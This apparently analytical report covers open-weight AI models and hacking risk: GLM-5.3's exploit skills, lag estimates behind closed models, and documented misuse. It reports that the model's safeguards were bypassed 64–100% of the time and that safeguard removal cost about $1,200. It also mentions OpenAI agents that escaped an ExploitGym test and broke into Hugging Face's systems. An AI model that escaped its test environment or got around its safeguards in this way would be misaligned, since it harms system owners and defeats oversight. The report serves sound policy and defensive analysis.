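At Anthropic's rate of 12%, three independent attempts would give a 32% chance of at least one success. The real gain is smaller, because the model finds some tasks easy and can't do others however often it tries. But an attacker can usually try again, so a best-of-three score may reflect the risk more realistically. The testers also used different software around the model, and the Japanese institute could not work out how much each of its three changes had contributed.

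All four figures are for known flaws in V8 running by itself. In a real browser, an attacker would also need to get past the sandbox, which keeps a hijacked component from reaching the rest of the computer.

### How the hardened model behaved

GLM-5.3's refusals were still weak after two weeks of hardening. Irregular tested the weights Zhipu officially released, and the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards and succeeded 64–100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but those safeguards include filters on Anthropic's servers, so the results don't compare safety tuning alone.

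We can't tell how much the two-week delay helped without test results from before the hardening. Zhipu may have made the model better at refusing openly criminal requests, which GLM-5.2 already refused, while still letting it do technical work with no stated purpose.

Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports that unrestricted versions were circulating by the end of September.

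GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than Kimi K3. At 8 bits each, its 753 billion weights take up about 753 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H200 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the server would cost $384 a day, half as much as the two that K3 needs. Many attackers would not need even that server. According to Le Fil IA, the smaller Flash model built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Zhipu's API prices.

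Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It competes with Zhipu for programmers and security customers and sells only closed models. Public alarm about open weights could lead to rules that hurt its rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. Its capability results are still believable, because Zhipu and the Japanese institute also found that GLM-5.3 at least doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score. Irregular's experience supports the claim about weak refusals. The comparison with Mythos Preview is harder to check because Anthropic controls who can use that model.

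Other participants also have interests. Newsroom America (2026) contrasts the caution of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models and whose company sells chips to whoever runs them.

### What two weeks could change

Two weeks is enough time to test a model, adjust its refusals and report flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, but it is very little time to fix more than 2,000 flaws, especially when many maintainers are volunteers. Companies also often take much longer to install a fix than maintainers take to write it.

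The delay also gave some defenders little extra warning, because participants in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview since April, more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The two weeks helped Zhipu's own partners most, because they could use GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions before attackers had the weights.

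Zhipu chose the length of the delay before it had finished testing. It could instead have set a condition for release, such as maintainers fixing the most serious flaws in the ledger, or the model staying below some level of exploit skill after testers removed its refusals. The second condition might have kept the weights private indefinitely, because two weeks of safety tuning cannot remove skills the model has learned. Zhipu acknowledged in its launch post that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

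An indefinite delay would have been commercially hard for Zhipu. Its capacity to serve customers was limited, and eWeek quoted Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea as saying that demand from AI agents would raise Zhipu's inference costs and losses. Publishing the weights lets other companies pay for some of the chips needed to run the model. Zhipu was also under no obvious legal pressure to wait, because Beijing proposed export controls on some AI hacking technologies only in October.

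Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Zhipu too, and an incident a few weeks earlier weakened its warning. OpenAI's agents had escaped from an ExploitGym test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, even though OpenAI had kept the weights private.

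*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that such alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had not achieved arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task in July. That argument no longer holds after the later tests of GLM-5.3. Brockman was right about what the model could do, but his prediction was about how much more harm attackers would cause with it, which benchmark scores do not measure.

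### Defenders outside the restricted programmes

The break-in at Hugging Face is also the best example of why defenders might want open weights. Axios reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards made leading American models refuse to help. Investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct the attack, and a filter may not be able to distinguish this work from preparing an attack.

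Restricted programmes solve this for their members. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used library is much less likely to get a place than a large technology company, and an organisation under attack may not have time to apply. It may also be unwilling to send its private code and logs to an outside service, particularly one in China. Downloaded weights avoid all of these problems.

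GLM-5.3's lower cost helps attackers as well as defenders. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes it as a cheaper way for companies to scan their systems for flaws. In the Japanese institute's tests, GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the lowest scoring level, but its cost averaged $3.70 to Opus's $7.26. Running all 41 tasks cost $679, or about $17 each.

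Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should concentrate on securing their own and private systems, because everyone will eventually be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. GLM-5.3 supports the claim that such models will spread, since it came close to Mythos Preview within five months. But if they will spread anyway, the months before they do are valuable to defenders, and a developer that publishes early leaves defenders less time.

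Open access probably helps defenders most with flaws they can find and fix themselves. It helps less when a fix exists but thousands of organisations have yet to install it, because an attacker can use the model to build an exploit from the published flaw and needs only one organisation that hasn't installed the fix. In such cases, the Japanese institute suggests, a company could use its results to check whether it runs software with a flaw that open-weight models can now exploit, and prioritise installing that fix. The institute has not yet tested whether this would improve on existing methods for deciding what to fix first.

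Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October strained emergency security teams, though he takes this as a sign that the system is working. More capable models will find more flaws regardless of who holds the weights, and finding flaws was never the slowest part of making software safe.

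## How many months later downloadable models match closed ones

Estimates from 2026 of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two months to eight. Testers measured different skills and didn't all count from the same starting point. In one example, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### How testers count the months

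The simplest method is to find the first closed model that was at least as good as a new open-weight one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the lag as a subtraction:

lag = D − T

D is the date the open-weight model came out, and T is the date a closed model first scored at least as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, counting each open model from the day its weights became public. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published the weights of a better model. Estimates of the lag made on the day of a release are therefore shorter than the average over the year.

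A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability if closed models are improving quickly. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference on the index was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

CAISI also fits a straight line to the scores of each country's successive record-holders and measures the gap in time between the lines. The result then depends less on any single release, but the method assumes steady progress. It also compares American models with Chinese ones, which approximates a comparison of closed and open models only while the best Chinese models are open.

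Another approach rates models by how long people need for the tasks the models can complete. In 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes a study that did this for hacking. Ten security professionals helped estimate the times for a new set of 291 tasks. The best models had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. An open-weight model's lag is how long ago closed models could first handle tasks of the length it can handle.

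The table lists these estimates alongside those from the two government institutes and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a version of Epoch AI's index adapted for hacking.

| Open-weight model | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 4o4-ai | Hacking, by human working time | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | 8 months |
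| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as EconoTimes reports | Hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Overall ability | 2 months |

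### UK AISI's estimate for hacking

UK AISI concluded in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking. The range comes from two kinds of test that gave different results for the same model.

The first used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or exploiting a website. The easiest suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest require more than ten years of experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026. But only eight tasks were at expert level, so the comparison is least certain for the most dangerous skills.

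The second used simulated networks, including the 32-step attack that UK AISI later gave to Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so it finished level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking.

UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it fails to follow a long plan. If the problem is following long plans, the longer lag may not last, since developers are already working hard to improve their models' performance on long programming jobs.

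UK AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The lag has probably narrowed since then, but the evidence comes from very few models. Both ends of the new range come from GLM-5.2, so one good release from Zhipu could account for much of the change.

The lag in overall ability shows no such trend. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, and later at four. Raschka's figures for the lag at release are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

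### What CAISI's points mean

CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, using benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them it borrowed item response theory from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together. Here the students are models and the questions are benchmark tasks. On the scale of CAISI's charts, the formula is:

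chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

The model's ability is a and the task's difficulty is d. Every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by ten.

If a model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1. A model rated 200 points higher has odds of 10^(200/400), or about 3.16, so it solves the same task about 76% of the time (3.16 ÷ 4.16).

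V4 Pro was rated 800 and Opus 4.6 was rated 999, so the gap between them is almost exactly the one in the example. GPT-5.5, rated 1,260, would solve the same task about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

CAISI's overall rating weights the five fields equally, so it can hide uneven results. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but lost by 44% to 60% on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software tools in another programming language. For someone worried about hacking, the hacking results alone are more useful than the overall rating. For GLM-5.2, they gave a lag two months shorter.

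### Two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's own results make V4 Pro look much closer to the frontier. According to CAISI, they put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. But DeepSeek writes in its technical paper that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

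Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On several of the tests, the leading models all score close to the maximum, so a lag hardly shows. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The differences were larger on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported: a set of abstract puzzles (46% against 63%), a collection of hacking challenges (32% against 46%), and PortBench. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones V4 Pro did badly on.

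Another possible cause is contamination. A public benchmark's questions or answers can get into a model's training text, and the model may then score well from memory, much as GLM-5.3 did in the tests Pogorelec describes. Contamination is much less likely with PortBench and the abstract puzzles, which are not public. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

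Contamination can't explain everything, because V4 Pro fell behind on hacking challenges that are public. DeepSeek may have trained harder for the kinds of test it reports.

Small details of the test set-up also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

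Even a careful score gives only a rough estimate of the lag in months. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both of those models came out in November 2025, which suggests a lag of five months. But the confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end would make it no better than GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, while the high end would put it about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. This range overstates the uncertainty, because the other models' intervals are also skewed upwards and some of the error is probably common to all of them. Still, a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

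The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by only two or three months, but they place it on opposite sides of a jump in closed models' hacking ability. A four-month lag from August would match it to models from April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. A lag of six or seven months would match it to models from January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's tests support the April date for building exploits. Barry's index may cover other kinds of hacking at which GLM-5.3 is weaker.

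### Release dates and unreleased models

All these estimates compare release dates, because outsiders rarely know when a company finished a model, which can be long before its release. Epoch AI's data give 20 December 2024 as the publication date for OpenAI's o3, but 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version it tested. Counting from the December date makes any lag behind o3 almost four months longer.

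Suppose an American company spends three months testing a finished model and a Chinese company spends two weeks. If the Chinese model is released five months after the American one, it was finished seven and a half months after it. Raschka notes that the closed developers may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models. He counts only closed models that the public could use, which excludes Mythos Preview, so he would start measuring the lag for its level of hacking skill later than April.

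The right dates to compare depend on the purpose. Completion dates are best for measuring how far Chinese research trails American research. For defenders, the count should start when they can first use the closed model, because a model that only its developer can use doesn't help them prepare. It should end when the weights are public, which for GLM-5.3 was two weeks after the hosted version appeared.

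### A projection for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In tests with its safeguards switched off, it broke into a simulated network called Zero Energy in every completed run. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as more secure than the one Kimi K3 attacked, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

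Adding the measured lags to November gives a rough date for similar skill in downloadable weights:

| Assumed lag | Expected date |
|---|---|
| 4–7 months, UK AISI's 2026 estimate for hacking | March–June 2027 |
| 8 months, CAISI's overall estimate for V4 Pro | July 2027 |
| 6–10 months, UK AISI's estimate for most of 2025 | May–September 2027 |

For long attacks of this kind, June is a better guess than March, because GLM-5.2 was further behind on simulated networks than on narrow tasks. But GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy, and testers had assessed that model by the end of October, so the lag for this skill may need to be counted from before November.

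The same method would have worked reasonably well in April. It would have forecast a matching open-weight model four to seven months after Mythos Preview, between August and November 2026, and GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August. That is one success, for one kind of hacking, and UK AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the April jumps at all.

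### What could break the projection

The projection assumes that Chinese developers can keep up as training gets more expensive. A simple model shows why they might not. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year. A developer with one-tenth of its rival's compute would then need this long to match it:

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

Each further tripling of the disadvantage would add another year.

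Actual lags are far shorter than this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. In the simple model, general efficiency progress is too slow to explain that difference, so Moonshot must have had other advantages. It could copy published methods and avoid approaches that had failed for others, and it may have trained on the outputs of stronger models.

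These advantages might not grow as training gets more expensive. The next gains in hacking might need much larger base models, which Liang reportedly considered beyond DeepSeek's means, or reinforcement learning on tasks that occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If so, knowing how a rival achieved them won't be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American lead may be widening. But Zhipu's GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's exploit score without a new base model, which is a reason for caution about this argument.

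Having plenty of chips does not guarantee a short lag either. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's index. Ergo was 175 days behind closed models at release, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, so how much a company chooses to spend on an open model and how good its researchers are must matter too.

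The lag also depends on whether anyone publishes the model. Moonshot cut the hacking data for K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu has held back GLM-5.4's weights for safety work. If the leading Chinese developers all took steps like these, or their government stopped them from publishing, models with Astra's skills could exist in China for months before anyone could download them. American companies could also lengthen the lag by making it harder to collect their models' outputs for distillation. If someone stole an American company's weights, the lag could shrink to almost nothing.

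### The time defenders have

UK AISI regards the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. They can look for flaws with a model that is better than anything attackers can download, and they benefit if all of this happens before an open-weight model catches up:

time to get access + time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix < lag

If getting access and finding the flaw take a month each, and fixing it and installing the fix take two months each, the total is six months. That is soon enough if the lag is seven months, but not if it is four. AI can greatly speed up the search, but a hospital may still have to wait for a supplier's approval before it updates a scanner. An organisation that never gets access to the closed model has no head start of its own, though it benefits from fixes that others make.

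A fix can also help attackers before it protects anyone. Open-source projects often publish a code change some time before users receive the update, and the change shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such changes in the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have had to click only once. If defenders use a closed model to find hundreds of flaws, the fixes they publish will also show attackers where those flaws are, so defenders need to get the updates to users quickly.

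Open-weight models also tend to be cheap by the time they catch up. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid an average of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and estimated that GLM-5.2 would cost $6.12 at Zhipu's advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could try more than twice as many targets with GLM-5.2.

Defenders also have a growing number of flaws to fix. Lambert describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities and expects it to take a long time to level off. If defenders need longer than the lag to fix the flaws that one generation of closed models can find, attackers will be able to download a model that finds the same flaws before that work is finished. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic security, which can limit the damage from unfixed flaws.

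## What open releases add to misuse

A short lag gives attackers capable models sooner, but it doesn't show how many attackers use them or what those attackers could have done without them. Download and usage figures give a fair idea of how far the models have spread. Records of actual misuse are much less complete, and they skew towards models whose use a company can monitor.

### How far Chinese models have spread

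Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. The report counts any request for a model's files as a download, so a test program that fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches a model once and serves 10,000 employees from its own copy adds one.

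Hugging Face (2026) publishes its own national shares, which cover every kind of model on the site. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a reprinted China Daily article, gives newer Hugging Face figures for Qwen. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla ranking of models on OpenRouter.

| What the figure counts | Result | Source |
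|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models, to March 2026 | 1.15 billion Chinese, 723 million American | Lambert and Brand |
| All Hugging Face downloads over a year, as of spring 2026 | 41% Chinese | Hugging Face |
| Qwen downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, to mid-August | About 2.05 billion | CCPIT |
| New models that people adapted from existing ones, February 2026 | 70% from Chinese models | Lambert and Brand |
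| Tokens from OpenRouter's ten most-used open models, January 2026 | 73% Chinese | Lambert and Brand |
| OpenRouter's ten most-used models of any kind, August 2026 | Seven Chinese and open-weight | Hall |

Some reported totals are larger, though they count downloads rather than people. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports this as a six-month figure, while CCPIT reports it as a cumulative one that includes other sites. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) cites a Chinese ministry's count of 10 billion downloads for all the country's open models.

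Tokens are a better measure of use, but OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. In one week of November 2026, it processed 119.1 trillion tokens with Chinese models, or about 17 trillion a day. People's Daily puts daily use inside China at more than 500 trillion tokens. Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of AI use worldwide and 4% of revenue.

Most downloads are of models far smaller than the ones that worry security researchers. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three-quarters of Lambert and Brand's total. theCUBE Research cites Hugging Face data in which models with more than 100 billion weights account for only about 1% of downloads, though those data also cover models that don't generate text. Qwen's popularity is therefore weak evidence of how many people run anything like GLM-5.3.

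### Copies without safeguards

Some people adapt open-weight models to remove their refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models, made by other people, which stay in place when an original is deleted.

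Of the repositories in the study, 38% started from Chinese models and 57% from Western ones. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then settled a little below half. 10a Labs attributes the rise mainly to Qwen's general popularity, since most of the busiest producers still preferred Western models. If Alibaba had not released Qwen, many of the people who modified it would probably have modified Llama or Gemma instead.

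The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended a model without safeguards. They classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. At least one was a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. The other 75% could have legitimate uses. A published application is evidence of intent, but not that anyone used it or was harmed by it.

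### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The broadest claim about state-linked hackers is that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, attributes this claim to TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often. Some may also have used DeepSeek's own hosted service, in which case the published weights made no difference.

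An intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 is even harder to classify. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, reports that the Israeli security company Dream found up to eight AI agents working over four days. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The agent software was open source, but Dream never established which model it used, so the case can't be counted as misuse of either an open or a closed model.

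*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a smaller campaign that left better evidence. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, traced it to one Chinese-speaking person in Zhuhai, who relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, set up four other Chinese models and briefly tried tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. The break-ins that the AI agent attempted by itself failed. Some of the person's manual attempts succeeded, including one that extracted data, but none gave full control of an intended target.

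Other attackers have combined open and closed models. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held stolen source code and the attackers' own logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used both Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. They stole employee data from a Thai government system and exposed credentials from an Afghan one. They might well have been able to carry out these attacks with either model alone.

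The best-known malware that calls a language model is LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team described in July 2025 and tentatively linked to the Russian state group APT28. It sent requests to a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face. Alibaba had published the weights, but the attackers didn't run the model themselves, so the host could have seen the traffic and cut it off.

Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of people making intimate images of others without consent, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. They say the same of scams, fraud and blackmail. Image generators that run on a home computer have been public since 2022, so new Chinese language models probably add little to the harm from nonconsensual intimate images.

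There has also been substantial misuse of closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code for data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Both cases are better documented than almost any misuse of downloaded weights.

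### Who can see misuse

Anthropic could document those campaigns because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 "with zero visibility to any provider or defender" (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*).

Unequal detection rates can badly distort the public record of attacks. Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and downloaded ones in 300. If companies detect and publish half of the first group, and investigators trace 5% of the second, the public record will contain 50 attacks with closed models and 15 with downloaded ones. Closed models will appear to be used in more than three times as many attacks as downloaded ones, when they were actually used in a third as many.

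Investigators sometimes find attackers using downloaded models, usually because the attackers left logs or tools exposed. Careless attackers are therefore more likely to be found, which may be one reason the known campaigns look clumsy.

Some of the missing evidence is on Chinese companies' servers. DeepSeek and Zhipu can see what customers do with their hosted models, but Lee points out that Chinese developers don't publish reports of misuse as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If they reported more, they would fill part of the gap without changing their release policies.

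News reports overstate the role of open weights when they treat every attack that used a DeepSeek model as a consequence of releasing them. Unless investigators know where the model ran, they can't tell whether closing the weights would have stopped the attack. The available evidence shows that attackers use both open and closed models, but not which they use more.

### What attackers could do anyway

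Some people argue that open releases add little to misuse because serious attackers have other means. Lee describes a Chinese contractor group that ran a large scanning operation from 2018 to 2026, with NASA and the US Senate on its target list. Human engineers built its tools years before AI agents could do the work. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere.

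The argument is weaker for ordinary criminals. A threat analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios that hackers used to buy models made for crime, jailbreaks and stolen API keys from one another, but could build their own versions with GLM-5.2. Users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy the model's safeguards were to get around.

Criminals' lack of skill seems to have limited the damage so far. In June 2026, before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found was not very good. He also said that few criminals knew how to use AI to attack on a much larger scale. More capable agents require less skill from their users, so this limit is unlikely to last.

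### A model of who gets delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the disagreement mathematically. It considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is freely available; and defenders spread across many organisations. When a developer withholds an AI model, adversaries and defenders each wait for an adequate substitute, which they might get through theft, distillation or a foreign release.

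Each group has a constant rate of finding a substitute, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The amount that immediate release adds to the group's expected capability after t years is:

gain = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. The paper's main result is that if the model is equally useful to both groups and defenders are slower to find substitutes, release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries. Withholding the model then delays defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to delay.

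The table works it out for one year, with Commey's baseline rates and q set to 1 for everyone.

| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait | Gain from release after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Very long | About 1 |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do, as the result predicts, but opportunistic attackers gain the most because they had no other way to get the model. Whether release is good overall depends on how much harm these opportunistic attackers do with it. If defenders find substitutes faster than sophisticated adversaries do, the adversaries gain more from release than defenders. With substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

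Commey then adds costs and benefits to compare four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving selected defenders a head start before release, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing at once with minimal restrictions. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards is best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, hosted access is best in 32.3% of combinations.

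The case for immediate release with safeguards depends heavily on the assumption that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them. With the baseline's other values, this policy would do worse than hosted access if the safeguards deterred less than about 42%. Deterrence could easily be that low, since GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and an opportunist whose request is refused can download one of the altered copies that 10a Labs counted.

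The main result has a different weakness. Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but the most likely substitute for a closed model is now another company's open one. Both groups could download GLM-5.3 the day Zhipu published it. If most substitutes arrive this way, withholding a model delays both groups about equally, and the advantage goes to whichever group puts the substitute to use faster. Large models widen the gap in speed, since a state agency can easily rent the servers that Kimi K3 needs and a small hospital probably can't.

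The model is still useful for judging head starts. If selected defenders finish deploying protection at a rate μ, the chance that one of them does so before adversaries find a substitute and before the release at time τ is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In this formula, λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's baseline values (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), a one-year head start gives a 70% chance. A two-week head start, the length of Zhipu's delay for GLM-5.3, gives 9%. Commey made up these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

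### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict access to open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and countries without their own computing power would depend even more on those that have it.

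All the evidence for the first part of this argument comes from restrictions on things other than weights. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. Both are examples of people evading a rule, but neither measures whether the rule reduced use overall. In addition, the survey concerns public AI tools, many of which are hosted services whose operators can see what users do.

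The effect of losing access to weights depends on where people go next. Those who would have run a model privately may switch to a hosted service, where their use is more visible, or keep using an older model if they already have one. Gomes's prediction fits best when a hosted service turns people away and they move to a private copy. Hugging Face, a legitimate user, did this after its break-in and ended up with more privacy and fewer restrictions.

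Rai mentions a brief ban in summer 2026 on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which might have provided a better test. If the ban had moved customers to Chinese models, those models' share should have risen afterwards. But the People's Daily figures imply that Chinese models had led OpenRouter every week since about the end of April, so their lead began before the ban.

The argument about inequality has firmer support. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with such chips. A government without these data centres can rent a foreign service or run a small published model on ordinary servers. Restricting weights would remove the second option, although an affordable hosted service could provide much of the same benefit.

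Gomes proposes instead to build controls into AI chips, so that weights can circulate while the hardware checks how people use them. Such controls would do little about models that run on ordinary computers or on the millions of chips already sold.

### Defence, research and access

The benefits of open weights, like the harms, should be judged against what people would have done without them. Hugging Face's investigation is still the best example of their use in defence. According to Commey, investigators used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions and identify the affected credentials, and because they ran the model themselves, the evidence never left the company. This is a narrower role than the one in the headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, which credits the model with containing the attack.

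No one has compared this investigation with how it would have gone using another model. A closed developer could also have offered a verified victim emergency access, which would have served Hugging Face nearly as well except on privacy. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model ready for work those safeguards block.

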